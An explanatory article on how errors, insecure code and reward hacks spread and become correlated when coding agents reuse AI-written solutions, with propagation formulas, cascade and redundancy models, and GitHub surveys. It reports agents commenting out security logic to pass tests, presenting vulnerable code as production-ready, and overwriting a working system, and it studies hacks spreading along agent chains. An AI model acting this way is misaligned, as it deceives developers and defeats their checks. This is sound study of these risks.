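# How errors spread and agents grow alike when they reuse AI-written solutions found online

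## How one agent's published solution reaches another

A coding agent is a large language model that works through a programming task in steps, using tools such as a terminal, a code editor and web search. Developers use these agents to fix bugs, configure systems and write new features. Much of what the agents produce is published as code in repositories (the shared folders that hold software projects), comments on bug reports and answers on forums. Other agents search these places. An agent that finds a published solution may adapt it and publish the result, which another agent can then find, in a cycle called the reuse loop.

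Reusing a published solution saves work when the solution is sound, but it can also spread a flaw. Error propagation occurs when a flaw in one agent's output appears in another's because the second agent read the first one's work. It happens through retrieval, the process of fetching outside text by search or lookup and placing it in the model's context, which is the text the model reads before it answers. The flaws discussed here are ordinary mistakes, not the bad code that attackers plant for agents to find.

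### Once around the loop

Suppose a developer asks an agent to add a user search to a small web application. The agent writes this function in Python, and a test to go with it:

```python
import sqlite3

def find_user(db, name):
    query = f"SELECT id, email FROM users WHERE name = '{name}'"
    return db.execute(query).fetchall()

def test_find_user():
    db = sqlite3.connect(":memory:")
    db.execute("CREATE TABLE users (id INTEGER, name TEXT, email TEXT)")
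    db.execute("INSERT INTO users VALUES (1, 'ada', 'ada@example.org')")
    assert find_user(db, "ada") == [(1, "ada@example.org")]
```

The test passes, and the function returns Ada's address as the developer wanted. But it also has one of the oldest security holes in web software, SQL injection, because it pastes whatever a visitor types straight into a database query written in the language SQL. A visitor who types `' OR '1'='1` instead of a name makes the query's condition true for every row and gets back every user's address. The developer can fix this with a small change, putting a `?` in the query and passing the name to the database separately, so that the database treats the name as data and never as part of the command.

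Insecure code can pass a test that never tries a hostile input. For this reason, Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026) use two sets of tests in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*. Functionality tests check that a program does what its description asks. Exploits attack the running program, for example with SQL injection, and check for leaked records. For their experiments, they built insecure versions of whole web applications that still pass every functionality test.

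The agent might catch the vulnerability by reviewing its own work, but the evidence is mixed. When Sun and colleagues asked agents to look for bugs in code they had just written, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9% of cases. But the researchers asked only about code that had already failed an exploit test, so the figure doesn't show how often the same agents would raise a false alarm over sound code. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) evaluated agents on chains of twenty coding requests from real project histories and found that agents asked to review could barely distinguish correct work from incorrect work, and that everything afterward was built on the mistakes they missed. In everyday use, agents may not be asked for a review at all.

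An agent's published solution usually goes through an acceptance check, which is the test, vote, label or review that decides whether the solution stays and reaches others. On a forum, the check may be readers' votes. In a repository, it is often a person's review of a pull request, meaning a proposed change to the project. Some of this filtering is severe. *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users* (2026) cites an analysis of 6,000 terminal sessions in which only 44% of agent-written code survived into final commits, the saved versions of a project. Developers discard code for many reasons, though, and they have little reason to discard a function that works and passes its test.

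An agent's account of its own work can make review harder. For *What Breaks When LLMs Code?*, Al Hasan and Biswas (2026) screened 16,586 issue reports about AI coding tools and confirmed 547 safety failures. In one, an agent presented code as ready for production although it contained 16 high-severity SQL injection vulnerabilities.

*Agentic Much?* (2026) points out that agents leave configuration files and summaries of what they have learned in repositories, as well as code. In *From Agent Behaviour to Agent-Friendly Documentation*, Gao and Chen (2026) studied 557 recorded sessions and counted 1,401 times that agents wrote or edited documentation and 1,615 times that they consulted it. A quarter of all this activity concerned the agents' own plans, logs and working notes. Such notes go out of date, and in one of the incidents that Al Hasan and Biswas collected, an agent relied on an eight-day-old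 documentation file and tried to overwrite a working production system with redundant code.

Agents can even publish their work by accident. According to *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents*, a post on the forum LessWrong, some commercial websites turn every search query into a permanent page that search engines can index, so agents that search those sites leave fragments of their work in public web addresses.

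A second agent, working for another developer, now needs a user search and can find the first agent's version in several ways. OpenAI's *Web search*, a guide for developers, lists three actions open to a reasoning model: run a search, open a page, and search within the page. *You Know What I Mean* (2026) describes an agent with tools for searching code, issues and pull requests on GitHub, and for reading their comments and reviews. Often the agent doesn't need to go online. In the real sessions that *SWE-chat* (2026) analyses, more than 45% of tool calls are shell commands (mostly file and version-control operations), followed by file reads, edits and text searches. The published solution may therefore reach the agent because someone has already copied it into the project.

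A search tool matches pages to a query, but finding out whether the code on a page is safe requires running or examining it. Developers can narrow the search. OpenAI lets them list up to 100 permitted or 100 blocked domains, and *Building Effective AI Coding Agents for the Terminal* (2026) gives the example of searching only official documentation. That restriction would exclude a flawed forum answer, along with any reply that corrected it.

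Corrections may also reach agents late. OpenAI warns on its help pages that ChatGPT's offline search may return an older version of a page than the live one, without the exact time of indexing, so an author who fixes the function can't be sure that agents will soon see the fix. Cached results do have a security benefit. *Codex CLI Web Search Configuration* (2026), a practitioner's guide to OpenAI's coding agent, explains that a live page may contain hidden instructions aimed at the agent, and that the cached mode reduces this danger by serving results from an index that OpenAI maintains. But many agents then depend on one index, and an outdated copy there can reach all of them.

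The second agent may also see only a summary or part of the page. A developer who inspected Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, reported in *Inside Claude Code's Web Tools* (2025) that its fetch tool takes a web address and a question and returns only an answer with a little metadata. In the search-equipped agent of *BeyondSWE* (2026), a separate model, DeepSeek-V3.2, summarises pages before the coding model sees them. Other tools cut the text off at a fixed length, such as 50,000 characters in the terminal agent mentioned above. If the answer containing `find_user` has a comment under it that says "don't do this, it's injectable", a summary might leave out the warning. It is more likely to keep the code, since that is what the agent asked for.

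When the agent adapts the solution it has found, it could still replace the pasted string with a safe query, but Sun and colleagues' results suggest that it often won't. They gave five models the same C and C++ programming tasks in two versions of each project, which differed only in whether similar code elsewhere in the project was secure. Every model produced a smaller share of secure solutions when the existing code was insecure, with an average drop of 35.4 percentage points. When asked to explain the flawed code, the agents said in 76.5% of cases that they had followed other code in the project. An agent has good reason to imitate files in the repository it is working on, however, and a forum answer may well influence it less.

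Testing gives an agent another chance to catch an error. Gao and Chen found that agents tested less just after consulting documentation. The odds of a test within the next three actions were 0.39 times what they were otherwise, after adjustment for the stage of the task and a few other factors. This is only an association, and it covers documents inside repositories, not web pages. Still, it is evidence against assuming that agents check what they read. Even an agent that does test may copy the published test along with the function, and the copied test will also lack the hostile input.

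If the adapted function passes, the second developer's project goes public with the same flaw under a different name. A third agent then finds two solutions that seem to have been written independently. Reading more pages helps only if they have separate origins. *KISS Sorcar* (2026) describes an assistant whose instructions require it to visit at least ten websites in each research session, including GitHub issues, Stack Overflow and blogs, but ten pages that all derive from one bad answer provide about as much evidence as one.

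Passing text along can also introduce errors that the original lacked. Hammond, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI*, had GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 BuzzFeed news articles in different styles and answer ten factual questions about each article after every rewrite. Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite. These percentages shouldn't be applied to code, because GPT-3.5 is an old model and news stories aren't checked by a compiler. Running code for the first time exposes some errors but not others, so whether the flawed share grows from one round of reuse to the next (the ratio between rounds is the propagation factor, R) depends heavily on the type of error.

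### What travels

Some mistakes are plain, such as a fix that doesn't fix the bug or a call to a function that no longer exists. Al Hasan and Biswas give the example of `torch.gels()`, an obsolete function of the machine-learning library PyTorch that is incompatible with current versions. An agent that copies it into an up-to-date system will see an error at once and can look for another solution. The mistake survives where nobody runs the code or where the test machine has the old version installed. Other mistakes don't produce an error message. Another of their examples is a call to `pandas.merge`, which joins two tables, with its arguments in the wrong order. The call can run normally and still return the wrong rows.

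Hallucinated packages can also spread through published code. These are package names that a model invents and that do not exist in the registry from which programmers install software. Al Hasan and Biswas cite a study of 16 models in which 576,000 code samples contained over 205,000 distinct invented names. The invented name react-codeshift spread through public repositories even though installing a nonexistent package normally fails.

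Insecure patterns, like the one in `find_user`, get past the checks that stop plain mistakes, because the code runs, passes the test and does what the user wanted. Al Hasan and Biswas classify 41 of their 547 incidents as "insecure practices", which they define as code that functions correctly but breaks basic security rules. That count can't be used to estimate how common such code is, because it includes only problems that somebody noticed and reported. An acceptance check can stop an insecure pattern only if it includes an attack or a reviewer who knows what to look for.

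Some habits of coding agents look harmless but can hide errors. In *AI coding agents rely too much on fallbacks*, Goedecke complains that Claude Code, Codex and GitHub's Copilot keep adding a simpler backup method in case the main one fails. He asked an agent to group the pages of a wiki by topic with the Louvain method, an algorithm for finding clusters in a network. An agent given such a job will usually add a cruder method as well, such as grouping the pages alphabetically by name. If the Louvain code breaks, the program still produces groups, and the developer may not notice which method made them. A test that checks only whether the program produced groups will also pass. An agent that later copies the whole file copies both the broken method and the fallback that hides it. Al Hasan and Biswas also report a milder case, in which an agent generated deprecated legacy wrappers (extra layers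 of code around an old function) when it could have updated the function itself.

Agents sometimes pass an automated check without doing the task the check was meant to measure, which is called reward hacking. One agent in Al Hasan and Biswas's collection got around failing tests by commenting out security logic, which disabled it. To anyone who sees only the test results, the code looks successful and therefore worth reusing.

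### Why two agents make the same mistake

An auditor might find the same SQL query in two unrelated projects, each written by an agent. One agent may have copied the other, but there are two other possible explanations.

When two agents make the same mistake, the later one may have copied it from the earlier one's code, which it read directly or through a page that quoted it. Both may instead have used a shared source, meaning a page, repository or record that several agents consult, so that its errors can reach all of them. This could be a tutorial that a person wrote years ago. If neither agent read anything relevant, the mistake may have come from shared training, the overlap in data and methods that leads models to make the same mistakes without reading each other's work. Goedecke suspects training in the case of fallbacks. From his own experience with three tools, he guesses that code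 with a fallback succeeds more often during reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model gets rewards for successful results, and that models therefore learn to add one.

Records of what an agent read can help show whether it copied a mistake or made it independently. OpenAI's search tool, for instance, can return the complete list of web addresses a model consulted. Dates help too, since an agent can't copy code that didn't exist yet. A more direct test is to run the agent again without the suspect page. If it makes the same mistake, it didn't need that page to make it, though it may have copied the mistake from another one.

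The right repair depends on whether agents share an error through copying, a shared source or shared training. If they copied it, correcting the original isn't enough, because other agents may already be reading the copies. Somebody has to trace those copies, which is far easier if each one names its origin, and a security test before republication would keep new ones from appearing. If the agents use a shared source, a single edit can help every later reader, though cached copies may delay the effect. Switching to a different model would probably achieve little. In Sun and colleagues' experiments, the surrounding code acted as a shared source and lowered the security of all five models, which came from three companies. If the cause is shared training, editing web pages does almost nothing. Hammond and colleagues recommend diversifying agents and their underlying models, and monitoring for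 correlated behaviour. Diversity may be hard to achieve because, as they note, few organisations can afford to build leading models and the training data overlap heavily. An exploit test works whatever the cause, but it covers only the attacks that somebody thought to include.

The explanations can also combine. Two agents with similar training may enter similar queries, open the same page and miss the same flaw in it.

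All three cause homogenization, which means that agents' outputs become more alike, in their errors as well as their successes. This isn't always harmful. When Sun and colleagues placed secure example applications next to the one an agent had to write, the share of correct and secure programs rose by 4.4 percentage points on average compared with no examples; insecure examples lowered it by 3.4. The worry is correlated failure, where agents fail on the same cases more often than their separate failure rates would produce by chance. If two agents each fail on one task in ten and their failures are independent, both should fail on about one in a hundred. If they both fail on six in a hundred, asking the second agent to check the first gives much less protection than it seems to.

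Shared training is easy to confuse with another concern, that developers will train new models on AI text from the web. Hammond and colleagues mention that this could make correlated failures worse. Reuse through search, the subject here, needs no training. *A Threshold Model of Fault Propagation in AI-Native Software Ecosystems* (2026) notes that a coding agent can act differently because of the messages and test results it has encountered, even when the trained model is held fixed. A bad answer can therefore influence another agent as soon as a search tool can find it, and it stops influencing new readers once the page and its stored copies are gone. Training on the same answer would have no effect until the next model, and deleting the page afterwards would not reverse the change to that model's internal parameters, the numbers that determine how it responds.

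## Theory: when copied errors spread and when agents fail together

A flaw becomes more common in the reuse loop when agents copy it faster than they add sound solutions. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), from Meta and Duke University, turned this idea into a theorem in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, which studies reward hacking in chains of coding agents. Each agent read a few of the previous agent's solutions, all of which had passed the tests, and then wrote its own. The theorem predicts whether a rare hack becomes more or less common along the chain.

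### The propagation factor

Let x be the flawed share, meaning the fraction of accepted solutions that contain the flaw, and let k be the number of accepted solutions that an agent reads before writing its own. While x is small, two probabilities decide what happens next. θ₁ is the chance that an agent produces an accepted solution with the flaw after reading exactly one flawed example. u₀ is the chance that an agent produces an accepted solution after reading only sound ones. The flawed share in the next round is then about R times x, where R is the propagation factor:

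R = k × θ₁ / u₀

When flaws are rare, an agent almost never reads more than one flawed example among its k. It reads exactly one in a fraction of about kx of all attempts, and a fraction θ₁ of those attempts end in an accepted solution with the flaw. Nearly all other accepted solutions come from agents that read only sound examples, and these solutions make up about u₀ of all attempts. Dividing the flawed accepted solutions by all accepted solutions gives a new share of about kθ₁x/u₀. This formula omits terms of order x², so it holds only for small shares.

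Suppose 1% of the accepted solutions are flawed, each agent reads five of them, and θ₁ is 0.06. In 1,000 attempts, about 50 agents read a flawed example and three of them pass the flaw on. If agents succeed half the time, these three flawed solutions join about 500 other accepted ones, which makes the new share 0.6%. R is 0.6, and the flaw becomes rarer. On harder tasks, where agents succeed only a fifth of the time, the same three join about 200 others. The new share is 1.5%, R is 1.5, and the flaw becomes more common. Agents copy the flaw equally often in both cases, but on the harder tasks they produce fewer sound solutions to dilute the copies.

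The theorem assumes that each agent draws its examples at random from the previous round's accepted solutions, with every solution equally likely on each draw. It also assumes that, with the mix of tasks and the acceptance check held fixed, an agent's response depends only on how many of its examples are flawed. Finally, it assumes that agents who see no flawed examples sometimes succeed and never produce the flaw.

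The assumption of equal chances fails for web search because a few top results get most of the readers. A flaw on one of those pages reaches more agents than its share of all pages suggests, so x should measure what agents read. Old solutions also stay online, while the agents in Hu and colleagues' chains read only the latest round. This difference matters less, because a large stock of old pages slows any change in the flawed share but doesn't alter its direction. The share still rises if R is above 1 and falls if R is below 1.

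Reading more examples can raise or lower R. A larger k raises R directly, since k multiplies everything else in the formula. But θ₁ can fall as k rises, because the agent then sees the flawed example next to more sound ones and may notice that it differs from them. Which effect is larger has to be measured.

R describes only how a rare flaw starts to spread. Hu and colleagues point out that a flaw with R below 1 can still grow once it is common. An agent that ignores a strange pattern in one example out of five may well adopt it when it appears in four. With the numbers for hard tasks above, their proof guarantees that the flaw's share rises by at least a fifth each round, but only until it reaches 1%. Beyond that point, the outcome depends on how agents respond to two or more flawed examples.

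In a small group, a flaw can also die out by luck. On the same hard tasks, with 1% of solutions flawed, each attempt has roughly a 0.3% chance of producing another flawed solution. A group that makes 100 attempts has about a 75% chance of producing none, in which case the flaw disappears even though R is 1.5. With 1,000 attempts, that chance is about 5%.

An acceptance check can bring R below 1 only if it accepts flawed solutions at a lower rate than sound ones. Hu and colleagues show that a reviewer multiplies R by the acceptance rate for flawed solutions divided by the rate for sound ones. If R is 1.5 and the reviewer accepts 90% of the sound solutions, the reviewer must accept fewer than 60% of the flawed ones to bring R below 1. A reviewer who rejects half of each kind leaves R unchanged. An ordinary functionality test for `find_user` also leaves R unchanged, because it passes both the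 insecure query and the safe one.

To test the theorem, the researchers estimated θ₁ and u₀ for two Gemini models and compared the resulting values of R with what happened in the chains. For Gemini 3.1 Pro on hard tasks, they estimated an R of 3.40 (95% confidence interval 1.44 to 6.34) when the hacked example came with comments justifying the hack. Without such comments, the estimate was below 1. Hacks became more common in this model's chains as the justifications spread, which supports the formula. But the formula is difficult to use because R can change as agents rewrite the code and its comments, while the theorem holds the agents' responses fixed. R also varies between models, some of which almost never copied the hacks while others did so in most of their submissions.

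### Adding the mistakes that agents make unaided

The assumption that agents never introduce flaws on their own fit the experiments, because the researchers saw no confirmed hacks in the attempts where agents read only sound examples. It doesn't fit ordinary errors such as SQL injection vulnerabilities, which agents write even without using material from the web.

A simple extension, which isn't part of Hu and colleagues' theorem, adds a constant m for the share of accepted solutions in each round that contain a newly made flaw. The next round's flawed share is then about m + R × x. If R is below 1, the share settles near

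m / (1 − R)

If m is 1% and R is 0.6, a collection that starts without flaws has a flawed share of 1% after one round, 1.6% after two and 1.96% after three, and the share levels off at 2.5%. If R is 0.9, it levels off at 10%. An auditor who found the flaw in 10% of solutions might conclude that agents are very prone to it, although they make it on their own in only 1% of accepted solutions and the other 9% come from copying.

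The formula also helps in choosing a fix. When R is 0.9, reducing it to 0.8 through less copying halves the final share, and so does training agents to make half as many new mistakes. When R is 0.6, copying would have to fall until R was 0.2 to halve the final share, so preventing new mistakes looks more attractive. If R is 1 or more, the share doesn't settle at any low level.

These figures become rougher as the share of flawed examples increases. At 2.5%, an agent that reads five examples has a 0.6% chance of meeting two or more flawed ones, so ignoring that possibility causes little error. At 10%, the chance is about 8%, and the true level could be noticeably higher or lower than the formula predicts.

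### From reward hacks to ordinary bugs

Applying the theorem to ordinary bugs requires care because a reward hack, unlike an ordinary bug, helps code get accepted. In Hu and colleagues' experiments, a submission counted as a confirmed hack only if it contained a known trick, passed the default tests and failed a stricter set. One trick ends the test program with a success code before it can record a failure. An agent that can't solve a problem can still pass the default tests with such a trick, which is why hacks do well on hard tasks.

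The insecure query in `find_user` gives its author no such advantage. Suppose that 12% of agents copy the query after reading one flawed example among five, and that their functions pass the tests as often as everyone else's. If agents succeed half the time, θ₁ is 12% of 50%, or 6%, and R is 0.6. If they succeed a fifth of the time, θ₁ falls to 2.4% but R is still 0.6. Task difficulty doesn't affect R because it reduces flawed and sound solutions in the same proportion.

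The theorem therefore gives no reason to expect a flaw of this kind to spread faster on hard tasks. Agents might rely more on examples when they are struggling, which would raise R, but that is a separate hypothesis. Fallback code may be closer to a reward hack, since a cruder backup method can produce a result that looks acceptable when the main method has failed.

Other differences from the experiments could make bugs spread less easily than the hacks did, or more easily. The examples in the experiments came from other problems, but a trick for fooling the test program works on any problem. A bug in a user search can spread only among agents that write something similar. However, agents that search the web find pages about their own task, which makes direct copying easier. Some models may also have avoided the hacks because they recognised them as cheating. An insecure query doesn't look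 like cheating, so an agent's training against dishonest shortcuts would give little protection.

### When agents defer to earlier choices

Careful agents can also settle on a bad solution, even when their own tests point to a better one. *A Theory of Fads, Fashion, Custom, and Cultural Change as Informational Cascades* (Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch, 1992) explains how this happens among people. It uses an economic model in which people in a line each decide whether to adopt something. Each person has a private hint about its value and can see the choices of the people ahead, but not their hints.

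The same model fits agents choosing in turn between two published fixes for a bug. Suppose each fix is equally likely to be the better one, and each agent runs a quick private trial that picks the better fix 70% of the time. The first agent follows its trial. The second agent sees which fix the first chose and can infer the result of the first agent's trial. If the second agent's trial disagrees, the evidence is evenly balanced and the agent picks at random.

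If the first two agents both chose fix A, the third should choose A as well, even if its own trial favours B, because the two earlier choices outweigh one trial. But the third agent would have chosen A whatever the result of its own trial, so the fourth learns nothing new from that choice. The fourth agent is therefore in the same position as the third, and so is every agent after it. This is called an information cascade. Each agent reasonably ignores its own evidence, so later agents can't learn from that evidence.

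According to the formulas of Bikhchandani and colleagues, a line of agents with 70% accurate trials ends up in the wrong cascade about 25% of the time, while an agent that used only its own trial would be wrong 30% of the time. The thousandth agent therefore does only slightly better than the first. With 90% accurate trials, the wrong cascade occurs about 6% of the time. Cascades start quickly. Even when the trials are barely better than guessing, the chance that no cascade has started after ten agents is less than 0.1%.

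Publishing the trial results would solve most of the problem. If agents could see their predecessors' evidence as well as their choices, enough results in favour of fix B would eventually lead them to switch to it. After a hundred trials, each 70% accurate, most results would almost certainly favour the better fix. A repository usually shows which fix its developers chose, but it may not show what they tried or how it went.

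Cascades are fragile in the model. The people in it know that most of their predecessors copied the first few choices and added no evidence, so a little new public information can reverse the whole group's behaviour. A published test in which fix A fails might be enough. But an agent that counted each project using fix A as new evidence would become more confident with every copy, and one failed test would have little effect. Language models may not reason like the people in the model, so both the 25% and the fragility are predictions about ideal reasoners.

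### A thousand agents and one page

A flaw that many agents share can cause trouble even if it makes no agent less reliable on average. Suppose 1,000 agents answer the same question, each with a 2% chance of getting it wrong. If their errors are independent, about 20 agents fail, and that number varies little (its standard deviation is 4.4).

Now suppose that half of each agent's risk comes from one web page. The page is wrong with probability 1%, and all 1,000 agents copy it. The other half comes from mistakes that agents make separately when the page is right, so each agent's total risk is still 2%.

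| | Independent errors | Half the risk from one page |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of agents that fail | 20 | 20 |
| Standard deviation of that number | 4.4 | about 99 |
| Chance that all 1,000 fail | practically zero | 1% |
| Chance that two given agents both fail | 0.04% | about 1.0% |
| Correlation between two agents' failures | 0 | about 0.49 |
| Chance that a majority vote of three is wrong | 0.12% | about 1.0% |

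The average doesn't show how the pattern of failures has changed. In 99 cases out of 100, the page is right and only about ten agents fail, half as many as before. In the remaining case, the page is wrong and every agent gives the same wrong answer. Someone who tested the agents on a few dozen questions, each with its own page, might never see a bad page and would then conclude that sharing had made the agents more reliable.

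A vote among the agents can't fix this, because their agreement is good evidence only to the extent that they could have disagreed. If their errors are independent, going from three voters to five reduces the chance of a wrong majority from 0.12% to less than 0.01%. With the shared page, that chance never falls below 1%, however many agents vote, because they are all wrong whenever the page is.

### Programs written separately still fail together

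Removing the page wouldn't make the agents' failures independent. Software engineers ran into this problem decades ago with N-version programming, a method for critical systems in which separate teams each write their own version of the same program. The versions run side by side, and the majority decides the output. This can be very reliable if the versions fail independently. Eckhardt and Lee (1985) worked out when versions fail independently in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, written for NASA.

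Their model gives every input a difficulty, which is the proportion of programmers whose version would fail on it. The average difficulty is the failure rate of a typical version. Two separately written versions both fail on a given input with a probability equal to its difficulty squared, so their joint failure rate is the average of those squares. If the versions failed independently, the joint rate would be the square of the average difficulty. The actual rate exceeds this by the variance of the difficulty, so versions fail independently only if all inputs that occur in use are equally hard.

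Suppose every programmer handles nine-tenths of the inputs correctly, but 20% of programmers fail on each remaining input. A version then fails on 2% of inputs on average. If two versions failed independently, both would fail on 0.04% of inputs. They actually both fail on 0.4%, ten times as many, even though their authors never met or read the same page.

Eckhardt and Lee's formula also describes the 1,000 agents with their shared page. A question whose page is wrong has a difficulty of 100%, since every agent fails on it, and the variance in difficulty across questions gives exactly the 0.49 correlation in the table. A record of right and wrong answers therefore isn't enough to tell whether the agents copied a bad page or each found the same question hard, and we would also need evidence of what each agent read.

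Voting can make failure more likely on the hardest inputs. If 60% of programmers would fail on an input, a majority of three versions fails on it 64.8% of the time, and adding more versions raises that towards 100%. A multiversion program may still be more reliable overall than a single version, since voting helps on every input that fewer than half of the programmers get wrong. But adding versions doesn't always improve reliability, whereas it would if failures were independent.

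Knight and Leveson (1986), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming*, tested whether separately written programs fail independently. They gave students at two American universities the same specification for a program that reads radar reflections and decides whether to launch an interceptor against a missile, and told them not to discuss the project with one another. Each program had to pass its own set of 200 randomly generated acceptance tests, because a shared set would have filtered out the same faults from every program. The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million further test cases and compared the results with those of a heavily tested reference program.

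Six of the 27 programs never failed, and 23 were right on more than 99.9% of the tests. But several programs failed on the same test far more often than they would have if their failures were independent, and on some inputs eight failed at once. Even if every program had failed independently on 1% of the tests, a higher rate than any of them had, the chance of eight failing on the same input at least once in a million tests would have been about one in 5,000.

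The cause of these shared failures is less certain. When Knight and Leveson asked the students which parts of the problem were hardest, they gave surprisingly similar answers, which fits the idea that some inputs are hard for everyone. But the students could also consult textbooks and mathematicians, so two of them might have used the same book. Knight and Leveson allowed this deliberately, because companies that build software separately can use the same references too. Most of the students had only a few months of professional experience, so experts might have made fewer mistakes or different ones. But the experts' failures wouldn't necessarily be independent if they too found some inputs harder than others.

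One remedy is to have teams develop the versions by different methods. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* extends Eckhardt and Lee's model to this case and concludes that such diversity makes simultaneous failure less likely. In the example above, if one method has trouble with one tenth of the inputs and another method with a different tenth, two programs built by the two methods never fail together. The benefit disappears if both methods have trouble with the same tenth. For agents, using models from two companies helps only if the models have trouble with different questions, and measurements of how often models agree when they are wrong suggest that we can't assume this.

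### What a shared source costs and what it gains

So far, sharing has changed how failures cluster but not the average. In some settings it can also make the average worse, even if everyone switches to a better tool. *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare* (Kleinberg and Raghavan, 2021) proves this for a simple model of hiring. Algorithmic monoculture is their term for many decision-makers relying on the same algorithm.

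In the model, two firms hire one person each from the same pool, and chance decides which firm chooses first. Each firm can rank the candidates with its own human evaluator or buy a more accurate ranking from a vendor. The human evaluators make their errors independently, but the vendor sells both firms the same ranking. If both buy it, the firm that chooses second has to take the runner-up. With its own evaluator, that firm would often have a different favourite who was still available.

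Kleinberg and Raghavan assume that such a favourite is better on average than the runner-up, and that a firm does better when its competitor ranks candidates less accurately. Then, however accurate the human evaluators are, there is a more accurate algorithm that each firm will prefer whatever the other does. When both firms use it, both are worse off than if they had kept their human evaluators.

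The proof starts with an algorithm that is only as accurate as a human evaluator. If one firm uses it, the other does better with an independent human ranking. As the algorithm improves, the second firm eventually does equally well with either. It is then worse off than if both firms used humans, because its competitor chooses more accurately than a human would and leaves it weaker candidates. If the algorithm improves slightly more, both firms switch to it, but they are still worse off than when both used humans. They are better off only once the algorithm is much more accurate, because a nearly perfect ranking gives them the two best candidates.

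*Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) derives an upper limit on how much welfare a hiring market of this general kind can lose when firms act in their own interest. It concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in such a market, but leaves open how large the loss can be in several other models.

This particular loss doesn't occur with code, because any number of agents can use the same correct function, whereas two firms can't hire the same person. If agents copy a shared page, their average error is the page's error rate plus any mistakes they add while adapting it.

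The case for standardization is strong when a shared page is more reliable than an agent working alone. Suppose that an agent working alone fails 2% of the time, while a carefully maintained page is wrong only 0.5% of the time. If 1,000 agents copy the page faithfully, the average number of failures falls from 20 to 5, but the agents now all fail at once. The page is still the better choice unless 1,000 simultaneous failures do more than four times as much harm as 1,000 separate ones. They probably don't for a formatting function, but they might for the login code of 1,000 websites, because an attacker who finds the flaw in one site can use it on all of them.

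A shared page can also justify more careful review than any one agent's solution, since it is more practical for security experts to examine one database function that thousands of projects will use than thousands of separate ones. But agents can still share weak points even when their code is safer on average. Ganesh, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Homogenization in Multi-Agent Systems*, found that interacting coding agents produced fewer vulnerabilities overall but amplified specific ones.

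Good shared examples also slow the spread of flaws that agents copy from each other. Hu and colleagues extended their theorem to cases where some candidate solutions come from a stock that had passed the strict tests. In the earlier example with an R of 1.5, the flaw stops growing once about 9% of the candidates come from that stock. For the hacks they studied in Gemini 3.1 Pro, they estimated that this would take about 53%. When they ran the chains, the hacks grew without the added solutions, persisted when these made up 36% of the candidates, and declined at 53% and 69%.

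Agents that test what they take from a shared page can keep most of its benefit and avoid some of the joint risk. Suppose the page is wrong and each agent's test has an 80% chance of exposing the error. If the tests are independent, about 200 of the 1,000 agents fail instead of all of them. If the agents all copy the same test from the page along with the code, they either all catch the error or all fail.

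## Surveys of AI-written code and answers online

An agent that searches GitHub for an example will often find one in a project that other agents have worked on. *Agentic Much?* looked for signs of coding agents in 128,018 GitHub projects in February 2026 and estimated that 22% to 29% of them had used one. Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic Very Much!*, repeated the count in early April and got 26% to 33%.

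The sample favours established projects. Each had at least 10 stars (user bookmarks), 100 commits and 5,000 lines of code, and none was a copy of another project. Most of GitHub's hundreds of millions of repositories don't meet these conditions, but an agent's search may return code from them.

Developers use agents far more in newer projects. Of 12,794 projects started after August 2025, between 72% and 76% showed signs of agent use. In the median new project with agents, close to 30% of commits were made with an agent's help, compared with about 10% in older projects. But many of the new projects are tools for AI agents, and their developers were probably more enthusiastic about agents than most developers.

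Popular projects often include instructions for coding agents. In *What Open-Source Projects Tell Their Coding Agents*, Zarzycki (2026) checked 22,854 active repositories with at least 1,000 stars in October 2026. Of these, 26.3% had a file called AGENTS.md or CLAUDE.md in their top folder, where agents look for a project's rules. Among the 89 repositories with the most stars, 59.6% had one.

A project that uses agents may still contain mostly human code. Horikawa, Li and colleagues (2026) examined 1,226 repositories in *Agent or Human?*, all at least five years old and with at least one pull request from an agent. About 6% of the commits made to these repositories between June 2025 and August 2026 carried an agent's signature. Agents probably wrote a smaller share of all the code, since much of it is older than the agents, although agents' commits tend to be larger than people's.

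Researchers have counted many pull requests by AI agents but have no good estimate of their share of all pull requests. The best-known collection, AIDev, contains 932,791 pull requests by agents. Its curated part covers 33,596 of them, from December 2024 to July 2025, in 2,807 repositories with more than 100 stars. Developers merged about 71% of these. According to *For Coding Agents, the Repository Matters* (2026), only 39.7% received a review or comment from any account other than the author's, and 24.2% received a formal review. Some developers may have checked the code before their agent submitted it, but most of these pull requests show no public sign that a second person looked at the code.

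### How researchers recognise an agent's work

These surveys depend on traces that agents leave. *Agentic Much?* searches for four kinds: files that configure or instruct an agent, commits that list an agent as an author, branch names with a typical prefix such as `copilot/`, and labels on pull requests. It uses nearly 200 rules to detect traces of 63 tools. Its researchers checked about 400 examples each of files, commits and pull requests by hand and found very few clear false positives.

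Missed cases are a much bigger problem, because each tool leaves different traces. In *Promises, Perils, and (Timely) Heuristics for Mining Coding Agent Activity*, Robbes, Matricon and colleagues (2026) report that an October 2025 search of GitHub found about 2.1 million matches for the branch prefix of OpenAI's Codex but only 305 commits with its email address. For Claude Code, it found 2.7 million commits and about 21,000 branches. Counting only commits would make Codex look almost unused, and counting only pull requests would miss most of Claude Code's work.

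Khosravani and Mockus (2026), in *Detecting AI Coding Agents in Open Source*, measured this gap in an archive of more than 180 million repositories. They combined several methods and found 850,157 Claude Code commits up to October 2025. Searching by the agent's own account, as many studies do, would have found 3.3% of them. Other tools leave almost nothing in the commit history. GitHub's Copilot had configuration files in 92,276 projects in the archive's December 2024 edition but showed up in fewer than 0.5% of commits.

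Developers can also remove the traces. Claude Code lets them replace its signature with any text, and Cursor lets them switch its signature off. Zarzycki found that 7.5% of the repositories with rules on commit messages forbid agents from crediting themselves in those messages, about twice as many as require them to. *Agentic Much?* counts all commits whose traces have been removed as human.

The upper estimate in that survey is meant to correct for hidden use. In the April count, about 65% of the older projects with agent files also had commits with an agent's signature. If agent users without such files sign at the same rate, the survey misses 35 of them for every 65 it detects through their commits. But developers who keep agent files out of their repositories may well be more likely to switch off signatures too, in which case even the upper estimate is too low.

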